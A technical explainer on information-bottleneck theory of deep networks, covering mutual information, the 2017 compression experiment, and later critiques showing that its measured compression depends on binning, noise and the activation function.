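# Mutual information as a measure of what neural networks and learned controllers retain

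## What does information-bottleneck theory say a trained network does with its input?

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Machine-learning researchers use it to measure how much information about an input remains at a given point inside a neural network. Most networks have to discard much of that information. For example, a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs takes in hundreds of thousands of pixel values and outputs effectively one bit, so it must discard details such as the lawn, the lighting and the colour of the collar before it produces its output.

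According to information-bottleneck theory, training first makes a network's inner layers informative about the correct answer, then removes information about the input that the answer does not require. This loss is supposed to explain why the network can handle examples outside its training data. Naftali Tishby of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem developed the theory with a series of co-authors, starting in 1999.

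A layer is one stage of a network. It multiplies the vector of numbers from the previous stage by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and passes the new vector on. A recurrent hidden state, h, is the vector that a network for sequences carries from one time step to the next, and it holds whatever the network retains of earlier inputs. A learned controller, or policy, is a trained network that maps observations, or a history of observations, to actions, such as a robot's motor commands. The theory was developed for layers in classification networks. Below, X is the input, Y is the target (the correct label), and T is a representation, meaning the vector of one layer's activations for a given input.

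### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable is its average uncertainty, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Roughly, it is the number of yes-or-no questions that someone needs, on average, to pin down the value of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely values have 3 bits, and a constant has none. The conditional entropy H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, when T is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

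I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [ p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t)) ]

The sum on the right compares the joint probabilities of X and T with the probabilities they would have if the two were independent. If they are, every logarithm is zero, and so is the mutual information. Mutual information is never negative, is symmetric in X and T, and cannot exceed the smaller of their entropies. It also detects relationships that correlation misses, as Shwartz-Ziv (2022) points out in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and T is its square. Their correlation is zero, but their mutual information is about 0.92 bits.

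Mutual information appeals to people who study networks largely because it does not change under invertible transformations. Doubling every activation in a layer, shuffling the neurons, or applying any other function that can be undone does not change I(X;T). Researchers can therefore treat a whole layer as a single variable and compare networks whose individual neurons do entirely different things. However, mutual information does not measure how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted copy of X, made with a fixed key, has as much mutual information with X as a plain copy does.

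### Processing can only lose information

The data-processing inequality concerns variables in a chain. If T depends on X, and Z depends on T alone, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;T)

No calculation on T can restore something about X that T lacks. In a simple feedforward network each layer takes its input only from the layer before, so the layers T₁, T₂ and so on up to the prediction Ŷ form such a chain, and two rows of inequalities follow:

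H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Ŷ)

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

The lower row implies that if an early layer loses information about the label, no later layer can recover it. Likewise, if a controller computes its actions from a hidden state, those actions can carry no more information about past observations than the hidden state does.

Both rows compare different layers at one moment. They don't restrict how a single layer changes during training, so I(X;T₁) may rise or fall. "Compression" can therefore mean either a lower I(X;T) in one layer than in another, or a fall in I(X;T) within one layer during training. The inequality guarantees that I(X;T) never rises from one layer to the next, but it does not imply the second kind of compression, which is the surprising part of the theory.

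### Sufficient statistics and the bottleneck objective

Statisticians call T a sufficient statistic for Y if it keeps all the information X carries about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). For ten flips of a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient for the bias because the order of the flips adds nothing. Counting heads reduces 1,024 possible sequences to 11 possible counts. The full sequence is also sufficient, but the goal is a minimal sufficient statistic, the coarsest grouping of inputs that keeps everything about Y. It has the smallest I(X;T) of all sufficient statistics. Information-bottleneck theory favors such representations, which have high mutual information with the target and low mutual information with the input. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) describes this preference as an application of Occam's razor.

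Exact minimal sufficient statistics that simplify the data exist only for special families of distributions. The bottleneck relaxes the requirement by allowing the mapping from X to T to be random and allowing T to keep only part of the relevant information.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed this as a contribution to data compression, with no neural networks in view. The standard theory of lossy compression, rate-distortion theory, asks how few bits can encode a signal if the average error of the reconstruction must stay below some limit. Somebody has to choose the measure of error first, and that choice settles in advance which features of the signal matter. For speech, nobody knows the right choice. Tishby and his co-authors let a second variable settle it. A transcript has far less entropy than the recording of the same words, by orders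 of magnitude. If Y is the transcript, the sound of the speaker's voice matters only so far as it helps to identify the words. If Y is the identity of the speaker, the voice is the thing to keep. Once Y is fixed, the problem is to choose the mapping p(t|x) that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term counts the bits that T keeps about the input. The second gives credit for the bits it keeps about the target, and β sets how much credit each one earns. At β = 0 the best course is to send every input to the same point. As β grows without limit, the solution becomes arbitrarily detailed. (Some later work puts β on the other term, so that a large β means more compression. Readers of that literature have to check.)

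Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the solution:

p(t|x) = [p(t) / Z(x,β)] · exp( −β D[ p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t) ] )

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. An input x is likely to be mapped to a code t when the two imply similar predictions about Y, and a larger β makes the mapping more sensitive to differences between those predictions. Inputs that imply the same predictions therefore share their codes, however different they look. The divergence results from the minimisation and was not chosen in advance as the measure of error. The equation has to be solved iteratively, because p(y|t) on the right depends on the mapping on the left. Solving it also requires knowing the joint distribution of X and Y, which is unknown in most real problems.

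### Four representations of a three-bit input

A small example shows what the objective rewards. Let X be uniform over the integers from 0 to 7, so H(X) = 3 bits, and let Y indicate whether X is in the upper half. Y is the first of X's three binary digits, so I(X;Y) = 1 bit. Here are four possible representations of X.

| Representation T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
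| All of X | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Top two bits of X | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Y alone | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Lowest bit of X | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The entries come from the formula. For the top two bits, each x has probability 1/8 and each t has probability 1/4. Each pair (x, t) that occurs contributes (1/8) · log₂[(1/8) / (1/8 · 1/4)] = 2/8 bits, and the eight pairs add up to 2 bits. The top two bits determine Y, so the entry in the next column is 1.

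An information plane plots I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. All of X is at (3,1), the top two bits are at (2,1), and Y alone is at (1,1). All three are sufficient, so they lie along the top of the plot, but only the last is minimal. The lowest bit is at (1,0), directly below Y, because it keeps as much information about the input as Y does but none about Y.

A fall in I(X;T) does not show whether a layer has discarded noise or information about the answer. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) notes that in real networks, a representation can be compressed either because training removed irrelevant detail or because the model underfits and its representation has become uninformative for the task.

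Whether it is best to keep Y depends on β. Y alone scores 1 − β, and a constant, which keeps nothing, scores 0, where lower is better. The best choice is therefore Y alone when β is above 1 and a constant when β is below 1. The switch is abrupt because X determines Y exactly. With noisy labels, the boundary between possible and impossible points (the information curve) bends smoothly, and each β has its own optimal point on the curve.

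For the eight-value problem, successive layers of the theory's ideal network would be at (3,1), (2,1) and (1,1), each further left along the top edge. The theory also describes how a single layer moves during training. The layer might begin near (1,0), with random weights that happen to preserve the wrong information, climb to (2,1) as the network fits the labels, and then drift left to (1,1).

### From data compression to deep networks

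Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) first applied the theory to deep networks in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, a purely theoretical paper. They observed that because the layers form a chain, each has a place on the information plane, and one can compare that place with the best trade-off the data permit. They argued that the plane provides a standard for every hidden layer, whereas ordinary measures of error apply only to the output. By this standard, each layer should keep as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about the layer before it. They also drew the path they expected the layers of a typical network to follow, and labelled it hypothetical.

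Their argument for why compression should matter concerns generalisation, which means performance on examples outside the training data. A network trains on a finite sample of n examples, and the information that T appears to carry about Y in that sample may be partly an accident of the sample. They took over an earlier result that bounds the discrepancy. If T can take K different values and Y has |Y| classes, the bound allows a gap between the apparent and the true I(T;Y) of the order of

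K |Y| / √n

The more values T can take, the larger the gap that chance can produce. Tishby and Zaslavsky replaced K with an effective number of values, about 2 to the power I(X;T), but did not derive this substitution. It makes the possible gap depend directly on how much information about the input the layer keeps. Keeping one bit less halves the possible gap, which would otherwise take four times as many examples. The raw input holds more information about Y than any hidden layer, but it is so complex that the bound guarantees almost nothing about it. "Compression is thus necessary for generalization," they wrote.

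They were more cautious about what existing networks do. They saw no reason to believe the training algorithms of the day would reach the optimal point, and called for new algorithms that would push layers towards it. They also thought approaching the limit would require random mappings between layers, which ordinary networks lack.

### The 2017 experiment

Two years later, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported measurements in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) that indicated ordinary training does drive layers towards the limit. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, counted more than 700 citations of the paper, which had not then passed peer review. He attributed its appeal to the idea that the reason for good generalisation "can simply be read off a chart". Later studies disputed the result, but they all use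 this experiment as their reference point.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose a problem small enough to know completely. Each input was a string of 12 binary digits representing points on the surface of a sphere. The 4,096 possible patterns were equally likely, so H(X) = 12 bits. Rotating the sphere did not change a pattern's label probabilities, and the patterns fall into 64 groups whose members are rotations of one another. A pattern's group determines everything relevant about its label, and identifying the group takes at most 6 bits. At least half of the input information was therefore irrelevant by construction.

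The rule computed a rotation-invariant number from the pattern, subtracted a threshold, and passed the result through a steep S-shaped function that gave the probability of label 1. The threshold was chosen to make the two labels about equally common, and the function was made steep enough that I(X;Y) was about 0.99 bits, so the input almost completely determined the label.

The networks were very small. The deepest had seven hidden layers, each fully connected to the next, which narrowed from 12 neurons to 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and finally 2. The hidden neurons used the tanh function, whose output runs from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which at each step uses a small random batch of examples to estimate how to change the weights to reduce the error. The loss was cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error, with no explicit term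 to keep the weights small or the representations simple.

Activations are continuous, so to make them countable, the range from −1 to 1 was divided into 30 equal bins and each activation was replaced by its bin number. T then became a list of bin numbers, one per neuron, and two inputs had the same representation only if their lists matched for every neuron. All 4,096 input patterns were run through the network, and I(X;T) and I(T;Y) were computed from a table of the resulting lists. Binning limits how much information can be measured in the narrowest layers. Two neurons with 30 bins each allow 900 combinations, so a two-neuron layer can be measured as retaining at most about 9.8 of the input's 12 bits.

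The table covered every pattern, not only those in the training set, so I(T;Y) measured how well a layer had captured the rule. It serves as a proxy for performance on unseen data.

They repeated this for 50 networks, each with its own random starting weights and random selection of training patterns, and took snapshots of the information plane during training. The training set held 85% of the patterns in the main runs, and 45% or 5% in others.

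At the start, the deeper layers carried little information about the label because the randomly weighted layers before them had lost it. Over the first few hundred epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), I(T;Y) rose quickly in every layer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had expected this rise because training directly reduces cross-entropy, which is closely tied to I(T;Y). The paths on the plane then turned left as I(X;T) fell slowly for thousands of epochs, up to the last snapshot at epoch 9,000, while I(T;Y) held steady or rose slightly. This slow phase took up most of the training time, although no part of the loss function explicitly rewarded a lower I(X;T). The 50 networks started from different random weights but followed similar paths and finished at nearby points.

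With only 5% of the patterns used for training, the early rise looked the same, but in the later stage I(T;Y) fell along with I(X;T). Shwartz-Ziv attributes this to overfitting the noise of a small sample, and writes that the overfitting resulted mainly from the compression phase, which lost relevant information as it simplified the layers.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also tracked the gradients, the vectors that the training algorithm uses to update the weights. For each layer, they compared the average gradient with its fluctuation from batch to batch. Early in training the average was much larger, and the weights moved steadily in a consistent direction. At around epoch 350 the fluctuation became larger than the average. The training error was small by then, and the average gradient had nearly vanished, leaving mostly the noise of random batches. They called the two regimes drift and diffusion,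 and found that compression began at about the time drift gave way to diffusion. In the later version of the paper reprinted in his thesis, Shwartz-Ziv adds a run over different batch sizes, which showed a roughly linear relation between when the gradients changed and when compression started.

Among the same networks, those with more hidden layers needed fewer epochs to reach good accuracy. The trained layers were also very close to the theoretical limit. Each layer's mapping was a good match for an optimal bottleneck mapping at some β, and the best-matching β decreased from the first layer to the last. Finally, the trained weights of different neurons in a layer were almost uncorrelated. Very different sets of weights had led to practically the same point on the plane, so the paper concludes that trying to interpret single neurons in such networks is meaningless.

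### Four claims

The 2017 paper presents its results as one story, and later accounts tend to repeat it as one. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still set it out as a sequence, from a first layer that encodes nearly everything, through a transition which the randomness of training brings about, to a final layer that keeps only what the label requires. But the story contains four separate claims, and some could be true while others are false:

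1. Training has two phases, fitting and then compression.
2. Deeper layers retain less of the input.
3. Noise in stochastic gradient descent causes the compression.
4. Compression explains why networks generalise.

The two-phase claim is about how measurements change over training. In the 2017 networks, I(T;Y) rose early, and I(X;T) fell during a long second stage. Anyone who can measure I(X;T) can check whether other networks do the same, though the answer may depend on what counts as compression. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, for instance, uses a looser criterion than the original, counting compression whenever I(X;T) ends below its highest value in training, even if it was rising again in the last epochs.

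No layer of a feedforward network can hold more information about X than the layer before it, because of the data-processing inequality. The inequality doesn't determine how much is lost, and a network whose layers were all invertible would lose nothing. The further claim of information-bottleneck theory is that trained networks lose a lot of this information between the first layer and the last, and that what they lose is mainly irrelevant. In the sphere problem, that would mean losing the differences between patterns in the same group.

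Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute compression to noise in the gradients. On their account, once the training error is small, the average gradient almost disappears and random fluctuations dominate. The weights then wander at random among the many settings that keep the error low, and in the long run they settle into a distribution that is as spread out as this constraint allows. This, they argue, makes H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input given the layer, as large as possible. Since I(X;T) is H(X) minus H(X|T), and the data fix H(X), I(X;T) must then fall. Their evidence is that compression begins at about the point where fluctuations take over. The mechanism can be tested by training a network on exact gradients, computed from the whole training set at every step. Without the noise, the network should not compress in this way.

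The theory's most ambitious claim, and the reason it attracted so much attention, is that compression explains generalisation. The claim rests on the finite-sample argument of 2015 and on the observation that the 2017 networks both compressed and generalised well. Shwartz-Ziv, Amichai Painsky and Tishby later proposed a bound in which the generalisation error depends exponentially on I(X;T), once I(X;T) is small enough relative to the size of the training set. Under that bound, removing M bits of information about the input has the same effect as multiplying the number of training examples by 2 to the power M, so removing ten bits would be equivalent to a thousandfold increase in data. If compression is the explanation, networks that compress more should generalise better, other things being equal, and a network that does not compress should have trouble generalising at all. The runs with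 5% of the data already add a condition, because those networks lost information about the label as they compressed.

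## Is the information between an input and a layer finite, and what do finite estimates measure?

In most ordinary networks, I(X;T) is either infinite or unchanged by training, but all four claims require it to be finite and able to change. A network without internal randomness computes T from X by a fixed function. If X is continuous, I(X;T) is then usually infinite. If X comes from a finite list of distinct inputs, as in the 2017 experiment, I(X;T) usually equals the entropy of the list throughout training. The falling curves that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted depended on how they binned the activations.

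### Continuous inputs

Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and a single neuron copies it, so that T = X. If the range is divided into two equal intervals, knowing which one T falls in gives 1 bit about X. Four intervals give 2 bits, and 2ᵏ intervals give k bits. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) sets out the general definition of mutual information, which is the upper limit of the values that such finite partitions can give. These values grow without limit because X has infinitely many binary digits and the neuron preserves all of them, so I(X;T) is infinite.

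Passing the copy through tanh doesn't change its mutual information with the input. Tanh squeezes large values together, but it is strictly increasing, so different inputs still give different outputs.

I(X;T) can also be infinite when a layer has fewer neurons than the input has coordinates, even though the map from X to T can then no longer be undone. Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that it is infinite in every hidden layer for almost every choice of weights if two conditions hold. First, at least part of the input's distribution must have a density that is continuous on a closed, bounded region. Second, the activation function must either have a continuous and strictly positive derivative, as tanh does, or change distances only by factors between two fixed positive limits, as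 does leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that keeps a small slope for negative inputs. The exceptions, such as weights that are all zero, have probability zero if the weights come from a continuous distribution.

The proof tracks a quantity called dimension through the network. Roughly, if a variable has dimension d, each halving of the bin width adds d bits to its binned entropy. An input with a density over N coordinates has dimension N. Multiplying by a weight matrix almost always keeps the dimension at N, or lowers it to the number of neurons if the layer has fewer than N. The permitted activation functions do not change it. After any number of layers, then, the dimension is at least the width of the narrowest layer so far, which is at least 1. For any given input, however, T is a single point, with dimension 0. Each halving of the bin width therefore reveals more about X, without limit, so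 even a layer of one neuron carries infinite information about the input.

The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input. If a ReLU layer receives only negative inputs, T is constant and I(X;T) is 0. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* extends the infinite result to any deep network, which is therefore too broad. But I(X;T) is infinite if even one neuron in the ReLU layer has an output that varies continuously over some range of inputs.

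### A finite list of inputs

Experiments use finite datasets and commonly treat the dataset as the whole distribution, with each of its n distinct inputs equally likely. The input entropy H(X) is then log₂ n bits. A deterministic layer loses information only if it maps two inputs to exactly the same vector of activations. With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, almost no choice of weights does this, so I(X;T) is also log₂ n bits.

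In the 2017 experiment, each of the 4,096 input patterns produces a distinct activation vector in a layer T, so T retains all 12 bits of information about the input. It also retains everything the pattern reveals about the label, which is about 0.99 bits. Every layer would therefore stay at about (12, 0.99) on the information plane throughout training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that the movement in the published curves must come from estimation error.

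This also affects attempts to train networks directly on the bottleneck objective. Amjad and Geiger point out that with a finite dataset, the objective changes only when the layer starts or stops mapping two inputs to the same value, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training.

### Bins and noise

Binning makes the estimate finite and lets it vary, but the estimate then depends on the bin width. Let x be uniform on [0,1], let a neuron compute t = wx, and sort t into bins of width 0.1. At w = 1, the values are spread evenly over ten bins, and the binned entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. At w = 0.1, all the values fall into one bin, and the entropy is 0. Both maps are invertible, since dividing t by w recovers x exactly.

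| Weight | Bins of 0.1 | Bins of 0.01 | Bins of 0.001 | True I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 3.3 bits | 6.6 bits | 10.0 bits | infinite |
| w = 0.1 | 0 bits | 3.3 bits | 6.6 bits | infinite |

The binned value depends only on the ratio of w to the bin width. If training shrank w from 1 to 0.1, the value in the first column would fall to zero, even though the neuron had lost no information.

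Adding noise to t before measuring has much the same effect. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, the information is about 4.6 bits at w = 1 and about 1.5 bits at w = 0.1. The result again depends on how far apart the activations are compared with a length the experimenter chose. Geiger makes the same point about kernel density estimators, which place a smooth bump on each data point. The width of the bump takes the place of the bin width.

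Such an estimate can fall because the whole cloud of activations shrinks, as in the example, or because the activations gather into clusters. Both are geometric compression, which may or may not destroy information. Geiger illustrates clustering with 512 data points in four equally common classes, each forming its own cluster. If each cluster fits into its own bin, the estimate is 2 bits, the entropy of the label. If the bins are so large that one holds all four clusters, the estimate is 0 bits, and if they are so small that every point has its own, it is 9 bits.

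Some experimenters rescale the bins or the noise to each layer's range of activations at each epoch. In the t = wx example, that would give 3.3 bits at both weights, so the estimate would no longer reflect shrinking, though it would still reflect clustering. Planes drawn with fixed and rescaled bins therefore show different things, even though their axes have the same labels. Geiger concludes that results from different estimators cannot really contradict one another, and that some of the apparent conflict in the literature comes from comparing them.

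Binned estimates need not obey the data-processing inequality either. The true information about the input cannot rise from one layer to the next, because each layer is a function of the layer before it, but the binned version of a layer is not a function of the binned version before it. Geiger cites a network in which a two-neuron layer had a lower estimate than the twelve-neuron layer after it throughout training, because the narrower layer had fewer bins to fill. The layers of the 2017 networks narrowed with depth, which alone could have produced the falling binned estimates behind the second claim, that deeper layers retain less.

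### Goldfeld's noisy networks

Goldfeld and colleagues first recomputed the 2017 curves with bins of different sizes. As the bins shrank, the curves flattened towards 12 bits. But the falls with larger bins still looked systematic. To find the cause, they needed networks in which I(X;T) is finite and depends on the weights.

They added independent Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron, both in training and in use, so that each layer receives the noisy output of the one below. Small amounts of noise had little effect on accuracy. In a convolutional network (which slides small filters across an image) trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the average number of errors on the validation images was 50 without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. At the low noise levels, the internal representations also stayed similar to those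 of the noiseless network.

Goldfeld and colleagues designed a sample-propagation estimator to measure this information. A layer's activations are T = S + Z, where S is what the layer computes from the noisy layer below and Z is its own noise. I(X;T) is the differential entropy (entropy for continuous variables) of T over all inputs minus its average entropy for a single input. To approximate the distribution of T over all inputs, the estimator runs every input through the network and centres a Gaussian of the known noise width on each resulting value of S. To approximate the distribution for a single input, it feeds in that input many times, with new noise in the earlier layers each time, and builds a Gaussian mixture in the same way. It then computes the entropy of each mixture by random sampling. Goldfeld and colleagues proved an upper bound on the average error, but the bound grows exponentially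 with the number of neurons, so the method suits narrow layers.

In a single tanh neuron, the estimate depends on how well the outputs can be told apart through the noise. Goldfeld and colleagues gave the neuron four inputs: −3, −1 and 1 from one class, and 3 from the other. The weight starts at zero, where the four noisy outputs overlap completely and carry no information about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs spread apart and the information rises. Then the three outputs from the first class reach the flat part of tanh one after another and merge, and the information drops at each merger. Once all three have merged, about 0.8 bits remain, compared with the 2 bits that four fully distinguishable outputs would carry.

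The same thing happened in a noisy version of the 2017 network. In the fifth hidden layer, the estimate rose while the activations spread out, and fell from about epoch 80 as they began to cluster. Later the neurons saturated, which pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the layer's range and lowered the estimate further. Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a penalty that kept the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular and of equal length. Few neurons saturated, no tight clusters formed, and apart from small early fluctuations the compression disappeared. Test accuracy was 98%, against 97% before. A network with no nonlinear activation functions also formed clusters, and its estimate fell too, so saturation is not the only route. (Whether tanh and ReLU networks differ in this respect is a dispute of its own.)

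In these networks the binned entropy rose and fell with the estimated information, although the values differed. Goldfeld and colleagues inferred that earlier studies of deterministic networks had been measuring clustering. Their evidence is good in small networks with little noise. An example in their appendix contradicts their further claim that changes in the information always track clustering. With more noise, the activations still clustered and the neurons still saturated, but the information hardly fell. The noise had already made the members of each cluster hard to tell apart, so little more information was lost when they moved closer together.

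### Is geometric compression worth measuring anyway?

Goldfeld and colleagues suggest studying clustering for its own sake. Geiger also thinks the information plane is still useful if it is read geometrically, because it summarises the shape of a whole layer in two numbers per epoch and can reveal effects of training methods that don't show up in accuracy curves. Shwartz-Ziv, whose original claim was about information, writes that the Goldfeld study clarified the geometric effects of compression. By 2026, *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* presented the geometric reading as the accepted one for deterministic networks.

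Binned entropy, however, works as a measure of clustering only in small layers. On the MNIST network, Goldfeld and colleagues divided each neuron's range into just two bins and still got about 13.3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of images (10,000), for every layer at every epoch. The layers had so many neurons that practically every image had its own pattern of bins. Clustering was still taking place, since binned entropy fell for most single units in the third layer, and in the last two layers the distances between images of the same digit became clearly smaller than those between different digits. Measuring these distances directly is a better way to study clustering.

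Under the geometric reading, the generalisation bounds also no longer explain why compression should help. They use the true I(X;T), and halving the distances between activations does not reduce it. Amjad and Geiger note that such a bound is infinite, and therefore useless, for deterministic networks with continuous inputs. Clustering may still make a classifier more reliable, since well-separated groups are easier to tell apart, but that would need its own explanation, and the network with the weight penalty did well without clustering.

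### Finite precision and real noise

Computers store activations with a limited number of digits. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) uses this limit to justify assuming a finite set of inputs, which keeps the mutual information finite and its bounds meaningful.

Finite precision makes the information between an input and a layer finite, but that information can still be constant. Standard single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, while the 2017 bins were about 0.07 wide, roughly a million times coarser. Two activations in the same bin are usually still distinct numbers, and the next layer receives both at full precision. Finite precision therefore doesn't show that a fall measured with those bins is a real loss of information.

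Finite precision can cause a real loss of information in extreme cases. Once the input to a tanh neuron exceeds about 9, single-precision arithmetic rounds the output to exactly 1, so all larger inputs give the same output. Coarser arithmetic makes this common. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* describes earlier experiments on the 2017 problem with 4-, 8- and 32-bit activations, in which hidden layers compressed when the activation function was tanh. In the paper's own networks, each hidden neuron outputs a single bit, so ten neurons can hold at most 10 bits, and any information measured as lost is also unavailable to the next layer. The finite-precision defence succeeds for networks like these, provided the measurement uses the precision at which the network runs.

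The claim that clustering destroys information is easier to defend when the network itself is noisy. If noise reaches the next layer, two activations that lie closer together than the noise's typical size are hard to tell apart, so clustering them does destroy information. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) stresses that the noise has to be intrinsic, meaning that the network trains with the noisy values. Noise that an experimenter adds afterwards to get a finite estimate does not qualify, because the network's layers never receive that noise.

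Even when noise is part of the network, its level must still be chosen unless something outside the measurement fixes it. Goldfeld and colleagues recommend the level that gives the best performance on held-out data, but they sometimes used more noise because lower levels require more samples. Their figures apply to the noisy networks they trained. Applying them to an ordinary deterministic network assumes the two are similar, which they checked only for the MNIST network. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) adds that with continuous inputs, the information plane of a network with additive noise still gives a geometric picture, but that geometry and information are genuinely connected in such a network.

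### When the input determines the label

Even if I(X;T) were finite and measured perfectly, the bottleneck objective would still have a problem when each input has exactly one correct label, as in many classification tasks. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that the theory behaves quite differently in this case.

In that case the information curve has a corner. It rises in a straight line from (0,0) to (H(Y),H(Y)), where T keeps only the label, and is flat from there on. As in the three-bit example, the best choice of T jumps from a constant to the label at β = 1, where all the points on the slope tie. Varying β therefore doesn't trace out the curve one point at a time, as intended.

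Kolchinsky and colleagues fixed this by squaring the compression term, so that the quantity to minimise becomes I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y). (They put β on the other term, which is equivalent.) On the slope, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are equal, so if each is r bits, the objective is r² − βr, which is smallest at r = β/2. For a label with an entropy of 1 bit, the minimum is at a quarter of a bit when β is 0.5, at half a bit when β is 1, and at the corner, 1 bit, when β is 2.

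Their second caveat is that every point on the slope of the curve has a trivial solution, which copies the label with some probability and otherwise outputs a fixed value. This solution scores exactly as well as any meaningful grouping, such as a compressed representation of photographs that merges two breeds of dog before it merges a dog with a teapot. Amjad and Geiger found a related weakness in the objective, which gives the same score to an output that one threshold can divide into two classes and to an output in which the classes alternate, so that no single threshold can separate them.

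Kolchinsky and colleagues used a noisy two-neuron layer as the bottleneck on MNIST. With the usual objective, they found only three kinds of solution: almost no compression, one cluster per digit, and a single cluster for all digits. The squared objective gave intermediate numbers of clusters, but the groupings were arbitrary. One run put the 1s in one cluster, the 7s in another and the other eight digits in a third, and further runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently.

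The third caveat concerns claims about depth. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described later layers as losing some information about the label in exchange for more compression. If a network classifies every training example correctly, no layer can have lost any of this information, because the output would then be wrong for some examples. On the training data, all its layers therefore lie on the flat part of the curve and can differ only in I(X;T). A small trade-off remains possible when the label is almost a function of the input, as in the 2017 problem.

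## Does the activation function decide whether compression appears?

With fixed bins, the activation function largely decides whether compression appears, since small tanh networks compress but small ReLU networks don't. With bins that adjust to each layer's activations, some ReLU networks compress too, depending on their starting weights. A penalty on large weights makes compression in ReLU networks much stronger. The task determines which parts of the input a network can discard and still perform well.

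Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested three of the four claims: the two phases, the role of gradient noise and the link with generalisation. They concluded in the 2018 conference version that "none of these claims hold true in the general case". In the journal version, they added that the claims reflect the assumptions researchers make to get a finite value for the mutual information.

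### The 2017 network with ReLU

Saxe and colleagues used the original code to reproduce the 2017 result, in which I(X;T) rises and then falls. They then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so the old bins from −1 to 1 no longer covered their full range. After training, they found the largest activation that any unit had reached at any epoch and divided the range up to that value into 100 equal bins.

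I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the output layer compressed, and its two neurons used a sigmoid function, which flattens at both ends like tanh. Both networks performed well on test patterns.

The contrast also appeared on MNIST, in networks with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 neurons. Saxe and colleagues used a kernel density estimator with a noise variance of 0.1. They kept the last three hidden layers small because the estimator is more accurate in few dimensions, and they used a single training run because the calculation required so much computation. On the 2017 problem they averaged 50 runs. The kernel estimator again showed compression with tanh and none with ReLU, although the fall was smaller than with bins. A third estimator, based on distances between neighbouring activation vectors, showed falls in several tanh layers and in no ReLU layer.

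They also tried two other activation functions with the kernel estimator. Softsign flattens at both ends, but more gradually than tanh, and it produced modest compression. Softplus, a smoothed ReLU, produced none. This suggests that compression depends on saturation at both ends rather than on a peculiarity of ReLU such as its sharp corner at zero.

### A one-neuron model

To explain the difference, Saxe and colleagues reduced the network to one hidden neuron. The input X comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The neuron multiplies it by a weight w and applies the activation function f, so its output is h = f(wX). T is the bin that contains h. Since X determines the bin, H(T|X) is zero, and

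I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that h lands in bin i. For tanh, this is the probability that X lies between f⁻¹(bᵢ)/w and f⁻¹(bᵢ₊₁)/w, where bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁ are the edges of the bin. The normal distribution gives these probabilities directly, so the binned information involves no sampling error.

The table gives the results in bits for four weights. The fixed bins are 1/15 wide, so tanh has 30 bins between −1 and 1, and ReLU has as many as it takes to cover its outputs. There are always 30 rescaled bins, sized to cover the outputs for inputs between −4 and 4.

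| Weight w | tanh, fixed bins | ReLU, fixed bins | tanh, rescaled bins | ReLU, rescaled bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

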